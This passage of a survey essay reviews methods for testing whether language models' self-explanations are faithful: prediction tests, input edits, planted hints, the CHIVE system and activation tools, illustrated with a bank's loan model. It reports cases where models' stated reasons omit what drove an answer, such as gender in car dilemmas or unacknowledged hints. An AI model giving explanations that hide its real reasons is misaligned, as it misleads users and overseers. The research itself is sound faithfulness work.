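| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score. In the Qwen family, the score rose with every increase in size, reaching 35.6 percent for the largest model, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. Some basic ability is apparently necessary for a model to explain itself, but greater capability beyond that doesn't reliably help.

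Scores varied widely between subjects. They averaged 42.8 percent on the diabetes records but only 6.0 percent on the car dilemmas, where all four Gemma models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent, so readers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations. A bank should therefore run the test on its own loan applications rather than rely on a model's average score on other subjects.

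No predictor can score perfectly if the target model gives different answers to the same input. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated that an ideal predictor, which always gives the model's most common answer, would score 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations scored about 35 percent, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

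The researchers had models write some explanations before their answers, so not all of the explanations were strictly post-hoc. The order probably made little difference. Chen and colleagues found similar precision for reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that the two were about equally helpful to language models acting as predictors. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models addressed to users helped predictors more than the models' long reasoning traces did, perhaps because the relevant points were easier to find in 135 words than in 722.

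### When every predictor gets it wrong

Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. About 5 to 15 percent of each model's explanations were highly misleading, including 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options would kill four people, but that swerving meant deliberately steering into pedestrians, and that keeping to the current path was generally preferable.

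The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. The explanation applies equally well to this version, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of not taking active measures in the first version, then swerved in the second.

The obvious interpretation is that gender influenced both choices and neither explanation mentioned it, but each model answered each version only once, so one of the switches could be chance. Running both versions many times would settle this. If GPT-5.2 kept choosing to spare the women, its explanation would have left out the deciding factor. If it chose at random, the explanation would still be wrong, because it presents the choice as following from a principle.

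A second case is closer to lending. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 a year, mainly because of her occupation. Its explanation discussed the gender pay gap but not race or marital status. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with otherwise identical details earned less than that. All the predictors had forecast that its answer would stay the same. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

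Despite such cases, the wider results don't suggest that models systematically hide their use of race or sex. In the income data, changing someone's race, sex or age hardly affected how often explanations were highly misleading, whereas changing their education increased it. In the breast cancer data, changing radiation therapy had the largest effect, raising the rate by 83 percent. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used relevant features.

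The label "highly misleading" is also stronger than its definition. An explanation gets this label if all the predictors are wrong after reading it, even if they would all have been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct the predictors' mistakes rather than caused them.

### Comparing a model's own explanation with another model's

Any sensible text about the input might improve predictions, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the three strongest models in each family and left out predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

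| Target family | Score with its own explanations | Score with other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than another model's explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low pay and junior position given her age and education. The researchers then changed her record to give her more years at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet's prediction didn't change. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they had read that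 model's own explanation, but not when they had read the other's.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The models that reason before answering may have drawn on that reasoning, but the Gemma models don't reason this way and still had a 1.7-point advantage. Li and colleagues similarly found that a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it.

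The table also shows that explanations from other model families scored 88 to 95 percent as high as the target's own, so most of the benefit didn't depend on special knowledge of the target. Each of those models was explaining its own answer, not the target's. An outside explainer that had studied thousands of the target's decisions might well do better than the target itself, but this experiment doesn't test that.

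### Choices that change the score

A weaker predictor has more to gain from an explanation. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4 to 84.2 percent. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain narrows the difference, but Qwen3-32B still scores higher, at about 34 percent to Gemini's 23. Hong and Roth found average gains of about 0.30 for a weaker predictor and 0.15 for a stronger one. Explanations also improved people's predictions in that study.

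Explanations help weak predictors partly by making them less likely to predict changes that don't happen. When the target's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 20 percent with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17 and 12 percent. An explanation can reduce such errors just by making the original answer seem well founded, even if it is wrong about what caused that answer.

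The five predictors mostly agreed on which models gave the more helpful explanations, with a coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. A tester can therefore compare explainers fairly well by using the same set of predictors for all of them, but scores from different sets are not comparable. If the explanations are for people, some of the predictors should be people. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average.

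The score also depends on how far the changed input is from the original. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues compared sets of inputs with up to one, three or five changed features, and the score fell as the distance grew. An explanation of one decision gives little information about a very different case, and predicting that case may also require knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. In one example, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

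Editing one feature at a time can create impossible cases, even when the changes are small. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to their datasets and got an executive on an entry-level salary, and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. To avoid this, they used real records.

Hong and Roth compared several ways of rewriting a question. When they added background facts, the stronger predictor already got 63 percent right without an explanation, compared with 41 percent for the weaker one, so an explanation could improve its score less. Replacing a key word with a related one often gave the largest gains for the weaker predictor, while changing a word like "all" to "some" worked well for the stronger one. No method was best in every case, so a tester who tries several and reports only the best can make explanations look more useful than they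 are.

Hase and Potts kept only the rewritten questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the target's. This forces the predictor to use the target's reasoning instead of answering for itself, and makes the test more sensitive. But the result then applies only to these surprising cases, not to the target's behaviour in general.

The predictor should see the target's original answer both with the explanation and in the baseline without it. When Mayne and colleagues left the answer out of the baseline, Qwen 3 0.6B, which had scored lowest in the main test, showed the largest gain in its family. That model gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one answer, whatever the explanation contained.

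The score is unstable when accuracy without explanations is already high. If that accuracy is 98 percent, one more correct prediction in 100 gives a score of 0.50. The tester should report both accuracies and the number of cases alongside the score. Separating the results for cases where the target's answer changed from those where it didn't also helps, because a predictor that always repeats the original answer will be right in all the unchanged cases.

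All these tests are easiest when the target model chooses between a few fixed answers. When a model writes summaries or medical advice, two different texts may both count as the predicted output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues) extends the test to these two uses, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correct prediction.

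### A useful explanation may still be false

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. This is reasonable, but their own comparison shows that an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. Claude's explanations of its own answers can't report what happened inside GPT-5.2, yet they helped observers predict GPT-5.2 almost as much as GPT-5.2's own explanations did. Models that learn from similar text probably weigh age, pay or blood sugar in similar ways, so a description of one is a fair guide to another.

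A text can also lead to the right prediction by persuading its reader of a particular answer. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested five models on clinical calculations from patient notes, and pairs of models reached the same answer about 25 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with the same text from another model or group of models, agreement rose to as much as 66 percent, even though they had first removed explicit statements of the answer. The models often agreed on wrong answers too. If a predictor reads a persuasive text and correctly predicts the output for the same input, this is therefore weak evidence that the target used the same argument. Changing the input makes the test harder to pass through persuasion, since the argument then has to fit the target's answer to a case it wasn't written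 for.

A true explanation can also fail the test. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that the outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose. If so, the explanation was faithful, but no predictor could use it to tell which option GPT-5.2 would pick next. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a case without running the model several times.

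Real records can also make a false reason look right. Suppose the bank's model refuses applicants from certain postcodes, where heavy debts are common. Most pairs of real applications that differ in debts will also differ in postcode, so an explanation based on debts will predict the model's decisions well. Inputs that break this correlation could expose the false reason, but they may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

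The bank can reduce the problem by looking for applicants on whom the two explanations disagree. Some applicants in the refused postcodes will have few debts, and some elsewhere will have heavy debts. The model should approve more of the first group if the debt explanation is right, and more of the second if the postcode is the real reason. A few dozen such applications would reveal more about why the model refused the illustrator than thousands on which both explanations predict the same decision.

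## Testing a stated reason by editing the input

When an explanation names a cause, such as the illustrator's debts, a tester can change that cause in the input, run the target model again and see whether the output changes. The tester can also edit the input first and then check the explanation. If changing only her postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the explanation should mention the postcode. Both checks require only the ability to run the target model, so no predictor is needed.

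A single edit can still mislead. Suppose the model refuses anyone with heavy debts or irregular income, and the illustrator has both. Lowering her debts leaves the refusal in place, even though they were enough to cause it. To discover this, the tester has to change both features, separately and together. If the model's answers to the same input vary, the tester also has to run each version many times.

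### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues automated the search for revealing edits. They trained a small language model, T5-base, to answer questions and explain its answers, and another model to insert words that would change those answers.

In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in an orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The target model answered that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, because "Not all men are tall." When the editor changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered that the sentences contradicted each other. The word "blue" had changed the answer, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention it.

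The editor tried four insertions at each of four positions. In 24 to 44 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset and the version of the target model, at least one insertion changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. One of the researchers checked 800 cases by hand and found none in which the explanation paraphrased the inserted word.

These figures count the inputs for which a search found at least one failure, so a longer search would probably find more. They don't show how often the model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word may also act indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues assumed that this was rare and that an explanation should mention the word anyway.

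Their other test turns the explanation into a new input to check whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer. In one case, the model explained its answer of "neither" by writing, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the two sentences. It answered that the second followed from the first, which contradicted its earlier explanation.

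On a dataset where the model had to pick which of two sentences defied common sense, 23 to 40 percent of explanations failed this test. On e-SNLI, 8 to 10 percent failed according to the results table, or up to 14 percent according to the text. The e-SNLI rate is low partly because the researchers could build a new input only when the explanation followed a known template, which happened in fewer than half the cases.

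### Letting the model choose the edit

The target model can also propose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify film reviews and sentence pairs, then edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The models then classified the edited texts, and the score was the share of edits that changed the answer.

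Larger models did much better, gaining about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models may instead be better at writing a negative version of a positive review, which would change the answer of any competent classifier.

Asking a model to identify its key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but less likely to change the model's answer. By these measures, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

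### Checking whether important words get more mentions

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explainer can pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input, because the explanation will then contain every inserted word. They also objected that the test treats every edit as either decisive or irrelevant. An edit that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent can count as decisive, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent counts as irrelevant.

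Their version measures how far an insertion shifts the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the edit. The score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, counted as 1 or 0.

In one example, Llama 2 70B was given a description of a carriage pulled by four horses and judged the statement "The horses are scrawny." Adding "joyous" before "horses" in the description raised the probability of "contradiction" from 23.6 to 94.4 percent, mostly by lowering the probability of "neutral". The model's explanation mentioned the added word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

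Suppose the bank adds one adjective to each of six applications and compares two explainers. Because only two decisions are possible, the shift is the change in the probability of refusal.

| Added word | Shift | Decision changed? | Explainer A mentions it | Explainer B mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seasonal | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| unsecured | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| modest | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
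| recent | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| local | 0.0 | No | No | Yes |
| quiet | 0.0 | No | No | Yes |

Both explainers pass the original test, since each mentions the two words that changed a decision. The correlation is 0.95 for A and 0.20 for B, because B mentions nearly everything.

The same thing happened with real explanations. Llama 2 70B's explanations on a set of commonsense questions left out 24.1 percent of the words that changed its answer, compared with 29.3 percent on e-SNLI, so the commonsense explanations were better by that measure. But their correlation was 0.083, compared with 0.411 for e-SNLI. The commonsense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones.

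The test still checks only for the word itself, so it misses synonyms and gives full credit to an illogical explanation that contains it. Llama 2 was also imitating 20 human explanations in its prompt, which probably influenced what it mentioned.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the work to 75 models. They found that a simpler score, based only on whether the answer changed, accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the original score. The simpler score can be used on commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Larger and more capable models were more faithful by every measure in the study.

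Large models still failed in individual cases. Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors, in a scene where someone else was entering a building. Adding "greyish" before "building" changed its answer from "neutral" (99.8 percent) to "entailment" (93.8 percent), meaning the man was definitely outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors. Few people would have thought to test "greyish", which is a good reason to include random edits.

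The correlation depends on both the explainer and the share of edits that change the answer. Suppose an explainer mentions 80 percent of important words and 20 percent of unimportant ones. If half the edits change the answer, the correlation is 0.60. If only one in ten does, it falls to 0.41. Testers should therefore report the two mention rates separately. Siegel and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by asking the model for both concise and comprehensive explanations, and measuring how well it separates important from unimportant words across the whole range.

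### Planting a hint

Random words rarely change a capable model's answer, so many researchers insert something more persuasive. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added a suggested answer to a question, or worked examples in which the right answer was always A, as described in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023). If this changed the model's answer and its reasoning didn't mention the influence, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. Models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, usually didn't mention the influence.

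Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked exam questions with and without a hint and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and merely repeating the hint didn't count. The table shows how often models acknowledged the hint's influence.

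| Hint | Best non-reasoning model | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 13% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A black square beside one answer | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| A long argument for one answer | 2% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |

Reasoning models did clearly better than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, which acknowledged the professor only 7 percent of the time. But when a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer acknowledged the reason. A high score on one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of a high score on another. Some of the changes after hints were due to chance, since models changed 1 to 5 percent of their answers without any hint.

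These models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. How often the models acknowledged the hint again varied with the kind of hint, and it also varied with the model's architecture and training. Both studies tested reasoning written before the answer, so post-hoc explanations need to be tested separately.

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short text has to omit some influences. They sampled each model's reasoning many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90 percent with 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B. More samples made little difference for the black squares or for hints hidden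 in metadata.

The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because even if each sample had only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent samples would include at least one mention 81 percent of the time. The illustrator receives only one letter, so a mention of her postcode in another draft wouldn't help her.

Zaman and Srivastava have stronger evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. For some models and hints, replacing reasoning that omitted the hint with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, and as many as 60 percent. Reasoning can therefore affect the answer while leaving out an important influence on it. The omission matters to a reader who wants to know whether a forbidden factor played a part, whether or not the reasoning affected the answer.

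### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with one another. The tests don't examine the process that produced the answer, which is what faithfulness concerns. A model could produce its answer and explanation through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. It could also be trained to appear consistent while hiding what drives its behaviour. Parcalabescu and Frank compared existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the tests gave different verdicts on the same models.

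Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This comes closer to measuring how the model uses its input, but they call it a measure of self-consistency too.

In reply, Siegel and colleagues argue that an edit does provide evidence about the model's process. If inserting "joyous" changes the output, then the output depends on that word in that context, whatever happens inside the model, and the tester can compare the explanation with this fact. They add that tests that look inside a model can also be unreliable. One method meant to detect from activations whether a model "knows" a statement is false often picked up unrelated features.

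Both sides are right, but about different results. If testing shows that an input changed the answer and the explanation omits it, the tester has learned something about the cause and found a gap in the explanation. An explanation that passes has been tested only against the edits someone tried, and it may still be wrong about how the model used the information. The debt explanation could pass every edit to the illustrator's debts and still wrongly describe the model as calculating her disposable income.

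### Whether the failures disappear as models improve

Mayne and colleagues raise a more practical concern, which they call the vanishing signal problem. A hint test only produces results when a hint misleads the model, and hints mislead better models less often. Eventually, the tester has too few cases to judge the explanations, and the lack of failures shows only that the model resists hints, not that it explains itself well. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

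Later work gives some support for this. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, rarely gave the same wrong answer to an exam question consistently enough for the usual hint test, so they had to use some hints that suggested correct answers instead.

The objection applies to misleading hints, not to input edits in general. Any good credit model should respond to a large change in an applicant's debts, and its explanations should reflect that however capable the model becomes. Mayne and colleagues accept this, and their own prediction test relies on ordinary changes like this.

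Testers can also look for odd behaviour that arises without a hint. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

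### Investigating unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find and investigate such cases automatically. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, even though max is 10. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, treating max as the upper limit.

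An investigator model then tried a series of edits. Renaming the two parameters to a and b reduced the error to 1 response in 30. The table shows this result and some of the others.

| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding script | 93% |
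| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The pair of names clearly mattered, and other names that suggested a range also caused errors. The rest of the script made little difference.

CHIVE has four steps:

1. It runs the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
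3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the target again on each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system discards weak cases.

An investigation costs about one to two dollars, not counting the cost of running the target model.

The researchers then turned the experiments into claims for other models to assess. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims with changes in between. The randomNum claim is true because the rate changed by 83 points.

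The gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that chance decides whether a claim counts as true or false. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates near 50 percent has a standard error of about 13 points, so a claim with a measured change of 30 points could easily be either. The drawback is that the test excludes rarer behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 40 percent of responses, even an edit that eliminates it changes the rate too little for the claim to count as true.

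The false claims are harder to dismiss than random ones, because the investigator thought each edit worth testing. Further filters removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that the researchers couldn't reproduce. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained.

### Why the written explanations are not the reference

Each investigation also produces a written explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues don't use these texts as correct answers. They expect many to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, because the investigator is a model that ran a limited number of experiments, and its edits may not have tested every cause. The change in the rate is a measurement, so it remains valid even if the investigator misunderstood it.

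The randomNum report lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma avoided criticising the code in order to be helpful. Yet asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error from 87 to 43 percent. That doesn't prove the idea, since the request may just have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully. But a 44-point drop is too large to count as a refutation, and under the researchers' own thresholds the idea would be classed as neither true nor false.

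The explanations also describe only behaviour. "The parameter names cause the error" is a claim about what happens when someone changes the names, not about the computation that turns those names into an error.

### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that turn activations into text. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in sentences, and sparse autoencoders break them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could use one of the tools up to five times.

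The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level. These are the results for Gemma, including those with two other models as predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
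| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on just reading the conversation, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did showing more positions in the text or having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target.

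The outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The researchers examined the autoencoder's sentences for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of them (0.6 percent). Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

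Without a stated link, the predictor could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which was the default value for an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. In fact, changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc".

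These results concern prediction from activations alone. The researchers didn't let the predictor alter the activations or the prompt, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how high a predictor can score under that rule. The same kinds of tool have helped uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models. In those cases, the description often stands out because it contains a concept absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

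Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting ideas that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are usually needed for this. They took four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, including the Russian reply to an English prompt, and asked older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. Opus 4.1's first three guesses included the published cause in 38 of 40 attempts, and Opus 4.5's did in 36. If good guesses are that easy to get, finding out which one is right is the harder task.

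### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The experiments also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each conversation, the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a given edit would have changed what it did. Earlier training of this kind mostly used planted hints, and its benefits carried over only to similar hints.

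The researchers trained on varied behaviour and tested on hints. They asked whether removing a hint would change the model's answer, which it would in half the cases.

| Model and hint | Influential hints identified, before and after training | False alarms, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
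| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the smaller model said "Yes" to almost everything, which is why its detection looked perfect. After training, it was better at distinguishing influential hints from the rest, especially for moral opinions. The larger model still said "Yes" too rarely and missed most of the influential hints.

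Both models also improved on new investigations, including some from a different source of conversations. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without training on the target, and slightly better than it on the full set of claims before filtering. Adding a penalty to Qwen3-8B's training kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty didn't improve its predictions, but it would let a developer add such training to a finished model without altering it much.

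Training the models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The researchers asked the models why they had given an answer and checked whether they cited the hint only when it had affected the answer. The larger model's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent, compared with 64 percent for Opus. The smaller model didn't improve. It learned to cite the user's moral opinion, but did so almost as often when the opinion hadn't affected the answer (82 percent of cases) as when it had (84 percent).

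On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. The explanations had become specific and confident, and were often wrong. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help, whereas Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations improved predictions for every model they tested. The difference may be due to the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no decisions, mostly about structured records, while Karvonen and colleagues picked out strange behaviour in open conversation. A bank's loan decisions are closer to the tasks Mayne and colleagues used.

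The researchers also had a model judge whether each explanation named the right cause, but found this unreliable because explanations often came close to the relevant experiment without matching it. When they kept only cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models mentioned that trigger more often. They treat this result as preliminary because the same system had produced both the training data and the answers.

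### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

If a model has privileged access, it should learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself, and trained the other model on the same claims. In both cases the other model did as well as the model itself, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

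This result conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found an advantage for self-explanation with the same pair of models when the questions were about hints. An earlier study by Binder and colleagues, which used other models, found no such advantage for hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may first need to learn how it generally behaves, and both models may still have been learning this from their varied data.

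The conflict with Mayne and colleagues' prediction tests is less direct. In those tests, a model's own explanations were slightly more helpful than other models' explanations, but the other models had never studied the model being explained. Karvonen and colleagues gave the other model thousands of examples of the target model's behaviour and found no such advantage. Theirs is therefore the stricter test of privileged access, although it measured yes-or-no predictions rather than written explanations.

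### Testing the bank's explanation

A bank that can run its own model can use the explanation to choose which edits to try, then measure their effects instead of asking anyone to predict them. Suppose the model refuses the illustrator in 28 of 30 runs, and the letter gives her debts as the reason. The bank lowers the debts to 10 percent of her income and still gets 25 refusals. It then restores the debts, changes only the postcode, and gets 3 refusals.

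By Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds, the claim about debts is false and the claim about the postcode is true. The bank should still test both changes together, and repeat the test with her income made regular, in case one reason for refusal was hiding another. It should also try a few edits that nobody expects to matter, since "greyish" turned out to matter. If the refusals persist after all these edits, the bank will have ruled out some explanations but not found the right one.

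## Testing explainers on models whose reasons are known

Editing the input can only test causes that someone has thought of. The bank can also test the explainer on a model whose reason for refusing applicants is known. It can train a copy of its model to refuse applicants from certain postcodes, have the explainer write letters about that copy's refusals, and count how many mention the postcode. The result helps the bank decide how far to trust a letter about its real model, whose reasons are unknown.

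The tester has to plant a reason, confirm that the model uses it, and score the explanations against it. The search-and-rescue study needed no confirmation because the planted reasons were in the agents' code. A trained model may not learn what its trainer intended, so the tester has to check whether it uses the planted reason.

### Models whose feature contributions can be computed

In the simplest tests, the known reasons are numbers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built models that add up the results of separate functions, so each function's result is exactly its contribution to the output. A credit score, for example, might be one function of income plus another of debts and savings together. Nobody can divide the second function's contribution between debts and savings, so the test compares it with the total that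 an explainer gives to both. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but all five began to fail as the number of inputs and interactions between inputs grew.

Most networks can't be written as a sum of separate terms, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define importance by changing parts of the input. Their image test uses silhouettes of computer-drawn birds with removable beaks, wings and tails. Some training images in the bird dataset they started from already lack parts, so removing a bird's wings doesn't create an unfamiliar input that might produce a strange output.

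In their test on tabular data, a network learned to say whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6,

where each input runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct importance of an input is the change in the network's output when that input drops by one step. It describes the network even if the network learned the formula imperfectly.

To score an explainer, they treat both sets of importances as shares of a total and add up the smaller share for each input:

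overlap = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ),

where eⱼ is the explainer's share for input j and gⱼ is the correct one. A perfect explanation scores 1. On the tabular data, a method that uses the gradient, or the slope of the output with respect to each input, scored 0.98. LORE, which fits a simple model around each case, scored 0.78, and four others scored between 0.56 and 0.64. No method scored above 0.38 on the silhouettes. When the researchers turned the birds' outlines into time series, the best score was 0.52 and the worst was 0.007.

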